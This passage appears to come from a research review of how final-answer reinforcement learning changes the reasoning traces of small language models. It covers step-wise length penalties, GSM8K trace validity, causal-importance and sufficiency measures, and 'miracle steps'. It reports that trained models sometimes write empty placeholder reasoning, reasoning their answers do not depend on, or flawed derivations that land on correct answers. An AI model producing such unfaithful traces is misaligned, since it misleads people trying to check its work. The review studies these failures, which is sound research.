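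Li and colleagues tried to remove repetition selectively. They divided each trace into chunks, $s_1$ to $s_K$, and measured how much each chunk raised the model's confidence in the correct answer $a$ to question $x$:

$$\ell_k=\frac{1}{|a|}\log p_\theta(a\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_k),\qquad g_k=\ell_k-\ell_{k-1}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\ell_0$ is the model's confidence before any reasoning. Most chunks contributed little, and only 4% had a gain above 0.5. When a correct response is longer than the median correct response in its group, it gets a penalty in proportion to the excess. Chunk $k$ receives the share

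$$w_k=\frac{e^{-g_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-g_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on chunks with low gains. Chunks also earn a reward for raising confidence above its previous maximum.

With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 9,988 tokens to 4,367, and its average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 11,733 tokens to 5,872, and its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%. The training also rewarded correct answers on 40,000 mathematics problems, so the accuracy gains may have come from that reward and not from shorter traces.

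LC-R1, which rewards brevity over the whole response, is a more useful comparison. With that method, the smaller model averaged 5,778 tokens per response and 40.3% accuracy. The stepwise penalty produced shorter responses and higher accuracy, which suggests that it was better at keeping the text the model needed.

However, text that raises the model's confidence is not always a necessary step, as the padded solution to the pencil problem shows. The probabilities below are invented, with $\tau=1$ and each line as a chunk. Before any reasoning, the model gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.10.

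| Chunk | Probability of 6 afterwards | Gain | Share of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 3 boxes. There are 5 children. | 0.10 | 0 | 26% |
| 3 × 12 = 36. | 0.12 | 0.18 | 22% |
| Check: 36 ÷ 3 = 12. | 0.12 | 0 | 26% |
| 36 − 6 = 30. | 0.90 | 2.01 | 3% |
| 30 ÷ 5 = 6. | 0.99 | 0.10 | 23% |

The penalty protects the line that states 30, but it falls almost as heavily on the line that states 36, which is also necessary, as on the unnecessary check. The model's confidence jumps only at 30 because only one easy division then remains. If the model can compute 3 × 12 without writing it out, it could learn to start at "36 − 6 = 30" without losing accuracy, and a reader would not see where the 36 came from.

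Halving a trace without losing accuracy therefore shows that the model didn't need most of the deleted text to reach its answers. Li and colleagues' measure can't show whether the remaining text still contains every necessary step, because it scores text by its effect on the model's confidence.

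## What happens to the steps of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics?

Two groups trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and then judged the content of its traces. Their results seem to conflict. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, reported more coherent traces after training, while Palandye and colleagues reported fewer valid ones. Neither group counted necessary steps, and the results give little reason to think that the final-answer reward removed many of them.

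Both studies list batches of 64 questions, 5 rollouts per question, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a KL penalty of 0.001 and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. They differ mainly in how long they trained. Palandye and colleagues made 580 updates, or five passes through the 7,473 training problems. Samineni and colleagues tested their model after 10 and 100 updates, and 100 updates is less than one pass at that batch size. Only Palandye and colleagues trained long enough to see whether steps disappear late in training.

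### Coherence in correct solutions

Samineni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each trace into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements and inferences, and then tag its errors. There were four tags:

- False Premise, for misreading the problem or inventing a fact
- False Rule, for a wrong operation or inference
- Calculator Error, for wrong arithmetic
- Format Error, for an answer outside the required box

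A trace with no tags counts as coherent. Missing a necessary step is one of five subtypes of False Rule, and the results do not report it separately. Coherence could therefore rise even if omissions became more common, as long as other errors fell by more.

One example in GPT-4o's instructions shows what counts as a missing step. Bob paid $6,000 for his acorns, and Alice paid nine times as much for 3,600 acorns. The trace computes 9 × 6,000 = 54,000 and then gives 15 as the price per acorn. GPT-4o should tag this as a False Rule because the trace never shows the division 54,000 ÷ 3,600. This standard is stricter than the definition of completeness used for the pencil problem, which the trace would meet because it states 54,000, the only intermediate result the answer needs. But the instructions also tell GPT-4o not to flag an error when in doubt, which would leave some real omissions unflagged.

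On problems that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, about 85% of the trained model's traces were coherent, compared with 0% of the base model's. The base model had to score 0% because Samineni and colleagues count a trace as coherent only if its answer is correct. A base-model trace that found 36 and 30 in the pencil problem and then slipped on the last division would still count as incoherent. The jump from 0% to 85% therefore doesn't measure improvement. The 85% is still informative, because it means that GPT-4o found errors in about 15% of the trained model's traces on these problems, even though their answers were correct.

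The comparison is fairer on problems that both models solved. On those problems, the trained model's coherence was consistently higher than the base model's and reached 96%. This is evidence against a general decline in the quality of the reasoning traces, at least over 100 updates.

Part of the gain measured over several attempts could be an artefact. Samineni and colleagues sampled 1, 4 or 16 responses per problem, and counted a problem if at least one correct response had an error-free trace. Suppose half of each model's correct traces are error-free. A model with 2 correct responses out of 16 will have at least one error-free trace 75% of the time, and a model with 8 correct responses will have one 99.6% of the time. The single-response results avoid this problem.

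GPT-4o was also an unreliable judge. Samineni and colleagues tested it on traces that people had labelled, 25 for each type of error and 100 with no errors, and its accuracy was 57.8%. Calling every trace error-free would have scored 50%, or 20% if the 57.8% is an average over the five labels. The figure may understate how well GPT-4o judges coherence. GPT-4o missed many format errors, which have nothing to do with the steps, and a coherence score depends only on whether a trace has an error, not on which type it is.

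Still, a lenient judge can greatly inflate the scores. If it passed 95% of sound traces and 60% of flawed ones, a model with 71% sound traces would appear to have 85%. If the judge were equally lenient towards both models, the measured difference between them would shrink but keep its direction. The comparison would be unreliable if GPT-4o were more lenient towards the trained model, perhaps because its traces looked tidier.

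Samineni and colleagues reasonably warn that better coherence does not guarantee valid reasoning. They also say that training improved coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions, but their experiment can't show this because they never count a trace with a wrong answer as coherent.

### Five rewards compared

Palandye and colleagues varied the reward. Their outcome reward is the usual all-or-nothing final-answer reward. Their process reward is the share of steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The mixtures combine the two:

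$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}$$

They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions. The trace scores cover four of the models and come from 45 of those questions.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Steps beyond the reference | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.13% | 56% | +3.00 | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | +3.64 | 77% |
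| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | +6.49 | 64% |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.10% | 60% | +3.49 | 84% |
| 0.5 process, 0.5 outcome | 57.40% | | | |
| 0.1 process, 0.9 outcome | 49.30% | | | |

In the paper's table, the process-only model had the lowest validity, the longest traces and the smallest share of matching steps. The body of the paper also describes its traces as verbose and often contradictory. But the abstract says the opposite, that process-only training led to "higher step validity and lower deviation from ground-truth chain length" than outcome-only training. That description would fit the mixture with 0.9 process reward.

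The paper's "CoT-Pass@1" scores are these accuracy figures, rounded. Under Wen and colleagues' definition, CoT-Pass@1 could not exceed the share of valid traces on these 45 questions, so the process-only model, which had the highest accuracy, could score at most 22%.

### How much did accuracy improve?

Palandye and colleagues say they tested the base model without written reasoning, so the 20.62-point gain from outcome-only training mixes the effect of training with the effect of writing out the working, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But they also report trace scores for the base model and print one of its traces, so they must have prompted it to reason at some point. Its accuracy and trace scores may come from different prompts.

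The untrained model's accuracy depends heavily on the test conditions. The developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 41.6% on GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt. *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman, 2025) reports 8.3% with no examples and a 128-token limit, which is too short for many of these solutions. From a baseline of 41.6%, the gain from outcome-only training would be about 12 points.

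The accuracy after training is less surprising. Samineni and colleagues had reached 55.9% with a model of this size in their earlier study, *RL in Name Only?*. The *Algorithm Baselines* page for verl, the training library both studies used, lists 54.3% for GRPO with LoRA and 56.7% for PPO, both starting from an instruction-tuned version of the model.

Process-only training beat outcome-only training by 10 points, or about five standard errors, so the choice of test questions can't explain the lead. Variation between training runs might, because each condition was run only once. Chaudhry's repeated runs of a larger model had standard deviations of 0.5 to 3.9 points. At the upper end of that range, the difference between two runs with the same reward would have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so a 10-point gap would be suggestive but not conclusive. Chance could also easily explain why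 the mixture with 0.1 process reward did 4.45 points worse than outcome-only training, though Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted.

Training settings can matter more than any of these differences. Using the same reward throughout, Dwyer and colleagues got 17.6% from GRPO with clipping and two updates per batch, and 40.7% with one update and no clipping. They tuned each method separately, so the learning rates also differed. Palandye and colleagues kept their settings fixed, which is the right way to compare rewards, but those settings may suit one reward better than another.

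### What the process reward rewards

Whether a process reward remedies missing steps depends on the denominator in its formula. Palandye and colleagues divide the number of correct steps by "total steps", which could mean the steps in the model's own trace or those in the reference solution. Here are both versions of the reward for the four rollouts of the pencil problem. The reference solution has three calculations, with results 36, 30 and 6, and a step counts as correct if its result matches one of these.

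| Rollout | Outcome reward | Matches ÷ steps in the trace | Matches ÷ steps in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full | 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| B, abridged | 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| C, wrong after a correct first step | 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| D, wrong | 0 | 0/1 = 0 | 0/3 = 0 |

Dividing by the model's own step count gives A and B the same score, so this process reward discourages skipping steps no more than the outcome reward does. If the divisor is the reference step count, A gets an advantage of +1.61 and B gets −0.23, so training favours the full solution.

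Both versions give C partial credit for 3 × 12 = 36, so GRPO can learn something even when every answer in a group is wrong. That could explain the higher accuracy. The process reward also depends partly on the answer, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces it.

The results fit better with a reward that divides by the reference count. Training normally raises the quantity it rewards, but 64% of the process-only model's own steps matched, against 79% for the base model. If the reward had used that share, process-only training would have reduced the quantity it rewarded. With the reference count as the divisor, extra steps would not lower the reward until the length penalty applied, and they might produce another match. Palandye and colleagues attribute the long traces to the model earning credit for each correct step independently. But the length penalty should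 also have applied to these traces. If the 45 questions are typical of their difficulty levels, their reference solutions average about 4.5 steps, so the process-only traces averaged about 11, far beyond the 1.5-fold threshold.

The matching figures also don't measure completeness, because a trace could match 36 twice and never mention 30. The outcome-only traces averaged about 8.1 steps, of which 77% matched, or roughly 6.3 per trace. The average reference solution has only 4.5 calculations, so some steps probably repeated a result that the trace had already stated.

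### How reliable are 45 questions?

The shares of valid traces correspond to 25, 18, 10 and 27 traces out of 45. The standard error of a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $N$ questions is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

The standard error for the outcome-only model is $\sqrt{0.4\times 0.6/45}$, or 7.3 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that the usual interval of about two standard errors either side tends to be too narrow for small test sets, and recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. The 95% Wilson intervals are 41% to 69% for the base model, 27% to 55% for outcome-only, 13% to 36% for process-only, and 45% to 73% for the mixture.

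In the comparison relevant to the final-answer reward, validity fell 15.6 points, from 56% to 40%. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of this difference would be 10.4 points, so the fall is 1.5 standard errors and could well be chance. The base model and the mixture are even harder to tell apart. The clearest sign of damaged traces in this study comes from the model trained only on the process reward, which was meant to improve them. Its validity is 33 points below the base model's, or about 3.5 standard errors.

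All the models answered the same 45 questions, so it would be better to use a paired comparison, which Bowyer and colleagues explain uses the change on each question instead of the two totals. The outcome-only model had 7 fewer valid traces than the base model. If 7 traces became invalid and none became valid, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. If 12 became invalid and 5 became valid, the figure would be about 14%. Palandye and colleagues give only the totals, so either is possible.

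These calculations account only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs or errors in judging validity. Palandye and colleagues do not explain how they judged validity. Their sample is also harder than the full test set. They chose 15 easy, 15 medium and 15 hard questions, so a third of the sample needs six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full set.

### Can both results be right?

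Samineni and colleagues look only at traces with correct answers, while Palandye and colleagues score every trace. In Palandye and colleagues' results, 56% of the base model's traces are valid, but only 33% of its answers are correct. Unless the model answered much more accurately on the 45 questions or with a different prompt, many of its valid traces ended in wrong answers.

In one printed example, James needs crepe paper to go around a rectangle of 20 by 15 feet. The base model multiplies the sides and answers 300 square feet, when it should have added all four sides to get 70 feet. Its arithmetic is correct and its steps are consistent with each other, but it has calculated the area instead of the perimeter.

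In the invented example below, the totals for valid traces match Palandye and colleagues' results for the base and outcome-only models.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound trace | 12 | 17 |
| Correct answer, flawed trace | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong answer, sound trace | 13 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, flawed trace | 17 | 24 |

Sound traces fall from 25 to 18, but their share among correct answers rises from 80% to 85%. Both studies could therefore be right, but only if nearly all the sound traces with wrong answers disappeared, which seems a strong assumption. It is at least as likely that the fall in validity is partly noise, or that the two studies' judges applied different standards.

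Definitions of a good trace also differ. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) distinguishes coherence from validity. Leaving out a step makes the next one incoherent, but that next step is still valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps. Palandye and colleagues count contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps all as failures of "validity", so a low score could reflect missing steps, wrong steps or both.

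The more specific evidence on missing steps is limited. Palandye and colleagues describe the outcome-only traces as short chains that sometimes omit key transitions, but these traces were slightly longer on average than the base model's, exceeding the reference by 3.64 steps rather than 3.00. From GPT-4o's analysis of the errors, they single out wrong derivations and wrong arithmetic as this model's faults, not missing steps. In the crepe paper problem, the outcome-only model multiplies the sides just as the base model does, so training did not remove a step there.

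Trace quality can also change when the reward and the accuracy stay the same. Dwyer and colleagues replaced clipping with a smoother limit on each update and got 39.7% accuracy, about the same as GRPO without clipping. A language model judge rated the responses clearer, more concise and more coherent. A change in the traces after GRPO may therefore come from the update rule rather than the reward.

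Researchers could measure the missing steps directly with the same materials. GSM8K's reference solutions list their calculations, and Palandye and colleagues' reward program already compares traces with them. If the program counted how many distinct reference results appear in each trace, it could score the base and outcome-only models for completeness on all 1,319 test questions. Both models would have to write out their reasoning under the same prompt, and someone would have to check a sample by hand for correct solutions that used different steps.

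## Does the model use the reasoning it writes, and could a reader check it?

On many puzzles, a small model trained with final-answer rewards barely uses the reasoning it writes, and a reader could not get the answer from that reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of problem. On 18 of them, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference to the trained model's answers. But where the reasoning ended up both unused and uninformative, a model trained to answer without any did just as well, so missing steps on those tasks are poor evidence that training eroded a skill.

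### How much does the answer depend on the trace?

To measure causal importance (CIR), Yu and colleagues cut the trace after its first token, then after its second, and so on to the end. At each cut, they make the model answer at once and record how likely it is to give the same answer as with the full trace. The score is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T),\qquad \text{JS}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

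where $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace, $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer given the question and the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability given the full trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions ("this answer" or "some other answer"), and $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of such a distribution. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

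The full solution to the pencil problem is 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30, 30 ÷ 5 = 6. It has 15 tokens if each number and symbol counts as one. The probabilities below are invented.

| Trace cut after | Number of cuts | Probability of 6 | JS from the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 to 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Tokens 5 to 9 (36 is written) | 5 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Tokens 10 to 14 (30 is written) | 5 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
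| Token 15 (6 is written) | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

CIR is (4 × 0.72 + 5 × 0.69 + 5 × 0.03)/15, or 0.43. If another model writes the same trace but gives 6 a probability of 0.97 from the first token onwards, its CIR is below 0.01, although the trace still states both necessary steps.

The score also depends on where the decisive text falls in the trace. Fifteen tokens of padding before the first step would raise CIR from 0.43 to 0.58, and the same padding after the last step would lower it to 0.22. A model that is guessing throughout also gets a CIR near zero, because even a trace that doubles the probability of an answer from 5% to 10% produces a divergence of only 0.007. A low score therefore does not always mean that the model had settled on its answer in advance.

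### Could a reader get the answer from the trace?

Sufficiency (SR) uses a second model, GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, as the reader. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace. They then ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

If we delete only the final 6 from the full pencil solution, the last line becomes "30 ÷ 5 =". GPT-4o-mini answers 6 with or without the question, so SR is 1. The same deletion turns the abridged trace into "Shared among 5 children, that is … each". GPT-4o-mini can work out 6 with the question, but without it, it doesn't have the number to divide by 5, so SR is 0.

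Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can score 1 without stating every necessary step. "30 ÷ 5 = 6" is enough to get the answer, though it never says where the 30 came from. A trace that copied out the question would also score 1, because the reader could then solve the problem unaided. A low score is more informative, since it means that even a capable reader needs the question to fill in what the trace leaves out. (Taken literally, this rule also gives 1 when GPT-4o-mini finds no answer either time. Yu and colleagues do not explain how they handled this case.)

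Four versions of the pencil trace show that neither measure is the same as completeness. The CIR scores use the invented probabilities above and count each word of the abridged trace as a token.

| Trace | Necessary steps stated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, from a model that needs the steps | 2 of 2 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Full, from a model that already knows the answer | 2 of 2 | Below 0.01 | 1 |
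| Abridged, with 6 as a lucky guess | 0 of 2 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | 1 of 2 | 0.03 | 1 |

The lucky guess has the highest CIR because the model's answer is not fixed until it writes 6 in the trace, and it then copies that 6 as its final answer. The answer depends on the trace, even though the trace contains no steps that lead to 6.

### Forty tasks

The main experiment used ReasoningGym, a library of more than 100 types of automatically generated problems, each with a program that scores the answers. Yu and colleagues chose 40 types that Qwen2.5-3B could sometimes solve, including Sudoku, ciphers, word sorting, geometry and matrix operations. For each type, they trained the model on 20,000 examples using GRPO, with 8 rollouts per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

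CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. If training had moved scores up or down at random, about 20 would have fallen on each measure, so these counts don't show a general decline. But higher accuracy didn't reliably bring better scores. It is more striking that 18 tasks ended below 0.1 on CIR.

Many of those traces had little influence from the start. Tasks with higher starting scores tended to have higher final scores, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR (1 would mean that the tasks kept exactly the same order). For a later test, Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which both scores had ended close to zero. On those tasks, average CIR had fallen from only about 0.1 to about 0.05, and average SR from about 0.2 to below 0.1.

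Tasks with larger accuracy gains tended to have larger gains in SR, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation for CIR was 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 40 tasks. The link with SR came mostly from tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains, which is consistent with 17 of 27 tasks. If so, every fall in SR happened on a task with a smaller gain. A natural explanation is that very large gains are possible only where the model learns to work out the answer in its trace, but the correlation alone can't establish this.

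Two tasks illustrate the difference. In one geometry task, the model has to find properties of a triangle, such as the point where its altitudes meet. After training, it wrote out the slopes, the line equations and how it calculated the intersection, and both scores rose. (An appendix reports that both scores fell for the same task and model, but the passage is about other models, so it may name the wrong one.) In the matrix task, the model has to apply a list of operations to a small grid of numbers, such as mirroring it or deleting a row. Accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to a plan. One trace lists the operations in order but never shows the grid after any of them. Those intermediate grids are necessary steps, so the trace is incomplete in the strict sense.

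Some traces contained even less. For a four-by-four Sudoku, the trained model restated the rules in one sentence and wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers. For Futoshiki, a similar puzzle with inequality signs, a Llama model of the same size wrote only "reasoning process here" by the end of training, copying the placeholder text from its prompt.

Yu and colleagues also trained models on five of the tasks with Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by response length. The Sudoku and Futoshiki traces they print are identical for the two methods. On simple equations, models trained with either method still showed their working. For 91a + 101 = 2103, each trace subtracts 101 to get 2002 and then divides by 91 to get 22. Dividing by response length therefore doesn't seem to explain why the puzzle traces were empty.

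Longer traces tended to score higher. An appendix gives correlations with length of 0.7 for CIR and 0.59 for SR in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Traces of almost no tokens scored low on both, as expected, since they contain almost nothing for the model to use or a reader to follow. High-scoring traces were also more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The same model judged SR, so the two results aren't fully independent, but SR barely changed when Yu and colleagues used a different OpenAI model as the reader.

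The results were much better on competition mathematics. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This is direct evidence that final-answer rewards do not always make a small model's reasoning less useful.

Passing the SR test does not show that the reasoning was right. Yu and colleagues print one trace from the trained model, for a problem asking for the area of the region where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le-|x|+3$. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. It computes the triangle's area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5, which matches the correct answer by coincidence. A reader could get 4.5 from that calculation, so the trace would probably pass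 the SR test.

### Training the model to answer directly

A low CIR shows that the finished model does not depend on its trace, but not whether writing the trace helped the model learn. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B again on the same tasks with the same settings, but told it to answer immediately and allowed no reasoning tokens.

On tasks where the reasoning model ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, it was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the model trained to answer directly. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. So the two measures identify the tasks where written reasoning helps this model. Where both were low, the trace brought no benefit at any stage.

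This comes closest so far to measuring the two success rates that should determine whether the model keeps writing its reasoning steps during training. The comparison is inexact because it uses two separately trained models rather than two styles within one model.

If the model never needed to write the intermediate grids in the matrix task, it lost no ability when it stopped writing them or failed to start. But on tasks where SR fell, the trace became a worse guide to the answer, even if the model solved more problems. A fall in completeness can therefore make the work harder to check without being a sign that the model reasons less well.

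The experiment shows that the traces this model wrote did not help it, but does not rule out that other traces could. On the eight low-scoring tasks, a short round of SFT on worked solutions before the reinforcement learning raised final accuracy and both scores. The model had apparently lacked a useful way to write out the work, and training with the final-answer reward alone did not produce one.

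The same control would help interpret the LogiQA result that prompted the trade-off claim. If an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to give only the answer letter did as well as one trained to write graphs, the links omitted from the graphs were probably not contributing to the graph-writing model's answers. If the letter-only model did much worse, the remaining links were still helping the graph-writing model answer, and losing more of them would be a concern.

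### Small models that read images

Several groups have run this comparison on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *To Think or Not To Think* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B with GRPO in two ways. One version had to reason before answering and received the usual format and accuracy rewards. The other had to give only the answer and was rewarded for an exact match. *Med-R1* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the first paper, did the same with medical scans. *Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used pictures cut into shuffled pieces, and *Think or Not?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to operate a phone from screenshots. The figures are percentages of correct answers after GRPO.

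| Study | Parameters | Task | With reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2 billion | Spatial questions | 70.36 | 76.76 |
| | | Visual puzzles | 52.50 | 70.85 |
| | | Image classification, 11 sets | 81.25 | 84.39 |
| | | Illustrated math word problems | 52.15 | 49.46 |
| | | Competition mathematics with diagrams | 16.45 | 13.49 |
| Lai and colleagues | 2 billion | Medical images | 69.91 | 72.48 |
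| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 3 billion | Two-piece jigsaws | 96.80 | 98.80 |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | 3 billion | Phone navigation | 74 | 58 |

The model did better answering directly on every task where the main difficulty was seeing what was in the picture. On the two mathematical tasks, it did slightly better when it wrote out its reasoning. The percentages fit test sets of 186 and 304 questions, so the leads would be 5 and 9 questions. The 7-billion-parameter version gained far more from reasoning on the same word problems, about 12 points.

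These comparisons are less controlled than Yu and colleagues' because the two versions often differ in more than the trace. In the jigsaw study, the direct-answer models trained for 2,000 steps and the reasoning models for 1,000. In Li and colleagues' study, the direct-answer reward also used a stricter definition of a match.

Li and colleagues tested whether models trained to reason used their reasoning. They gave the models an empty trace at test time, and scores on spatial questions and puzzles rose, but stayed below those of models trained to answer directly. The traces were therefore lowering scores at test time, and training with them had lowered scores further.

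They also used GPT-4o to find the answer implied by each trace and compared it with the answer the model submitted. Where the two disagreed, the submitted answer was right much more often. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that as their 3-billion-parameter model got better at jigsaws during training, its reasoning agreed less and less with its answers. In a 2-billion-parameter model from another family, the reasoning often shrank to the bare answer, and accuracy reached 99.3% with or without instructions to reason.

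In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) directly changed the length of a model's reasoning. Their 2-billion-parameter model had to identify types of aircraft, flower, car and pet. Under ordinary format and accuracy rewards, its reasoning got shorter as accuracy rose. The researchers then added a reward for keeping the reasoning within a set range, which they raised in stages from 0–20 characters to 60–80. Accuracy fell on every set of images as the range went up. This shows that the shortening was not merely a side effect of learning to classify, but we can infer little about detailed reasoning because the longest range is only about a dozen words.

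Better-written reasoning didn't help either. In a separate test without reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues trained the model by SFT on explanations from GPT-4o. It averaged 72.0%, compared with 80.2% for SFT on the labels alone. Most of that gap came from the cars, where the scores were 52.3% and 80.0%. On flowers and pets, the two scores were within half a point.

The pattern also appears in text classification. *GenCLS++* (2025) reports that responses sometimes shortened rapidly during reinforcement learning, and that including a rationale did not seem to improve accuracy. The evidence for video is closer to even. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (2025) compares Video-R1, which reasons before answering, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to answer directly. The direct model was ahead on four of nine scores and behind on five, though the two models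 were trained differently.

Phone navigation is the clear exception in the table. The model has to choose the next tap or swipe from the task, the screen and a record of its earlier actions. After GRPO, it was 16 points more accurate with reasoning than without. GRPO also cut its average output from 181 tokens to 88 while accuracy rose from 67% to 74%, so a trace can be half as long and still contribute a great deal to the answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues had first trained this model by SFT on annotated reasoning, which may partly explain why its traces were useful.

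A final-answer reward can even make a model reason more. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO with a reward for correct answers alone moved Qwen3-8B towards responses like those of its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The proposed cause is GRPO's advantage formula. If 2 of 20 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +3, but if 18 are correct, each gets only +0.33. Correct answers to hard questions therefore have the most influence on the update, and in this model those answers also had the most thinking-like text. Since the reward does not score reasoning, the effect depends on the model already reasoning more when it solves hard problems. On the ReasoningGym puzzles where Qwen2.5-3B's traces were empty from early on, this effect would have had little to amplify.

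## On harder mathematics, do correct answers rest on valid derivations?

Correct answers often rest on flawed derivations. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues had people check 403 correct answers that a 4-billion-parameter model, trained with final-answer rewards, gave to competition problems. Of these, 152 (38%) rested on flawed reasoning, but the researchers did not check the model before that training. Comparisons of models before and after training have had mixed results: flawed reasoning became less common in one model and stayed about as common in another, while in a third the reasoning contradicted the answer more often.

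### Six kinds of flawed correct answer

Yuan and colleagues used PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, to train Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then sampled four responses to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH and OlympiadBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked the responses and revised the list.

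| Category | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive Overgeneralization | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts it for every n | 21 |
| Outcome Irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected Operational Preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Unverified Assumptions | Assumes without proof that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
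| Numerical Coincidence | Gets 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Miracle Steps | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct value, x = 73 | 21 |

(The counts add up to 131, not 152. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

In four of these categories, covering 94 of the 131 cases, the trace omits something that a rigorous solution would include, usually a proof or a check rather than an intermediate result. For example, a student who divides by x without ruling out zero has still shown where the answer came from. Only the 21 Miracle Steps, 16% of the total, clearly lack necessary steps in the sense of the pencil problem.

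One published example of a miracle step comes from a problem about two unknown functions, f and g. After two failed attempts, the model writes the correct solution, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, with no derivation. It checks n = 1 and states that the solution holds for all n. It then makes a mistake that does not affect the answer, computing f²(n) as n² when f² here means applying f twice, which gives n.

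Another flawed trace looks much tidier. In this problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model works backwards but treats each of the three moves as a full round, so it undoes 6 moves instead of 18. Its arithmetic is correct, and it still gets the right answer, (−7, −1), because any two rounds return a point to where it was. The trace doesn't include this fact, which is needed to justify the answer.

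Flaws were much less common on the easier problems. Yuan and colleagues break down the annotators' verdicts by problem set only for this model combined with a second one, which was trained with a different reward. Across the two models, 14% of correct answers on MATH had flawed reasoning, compared with 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench.

### Does the model already know the answer?

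Yuan and colleagues suspected that miracle steps occur when the model recalls an answer from its earlier training but can't derive it. To test this, they made the trained model give only a final answer, with no reasoning. They used beam search, which builds answers token by token and keeps the most probable candidates at each stage. The correct answer was among the top 64 candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. It was among them for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems whose solutions had other kinds of flaw.

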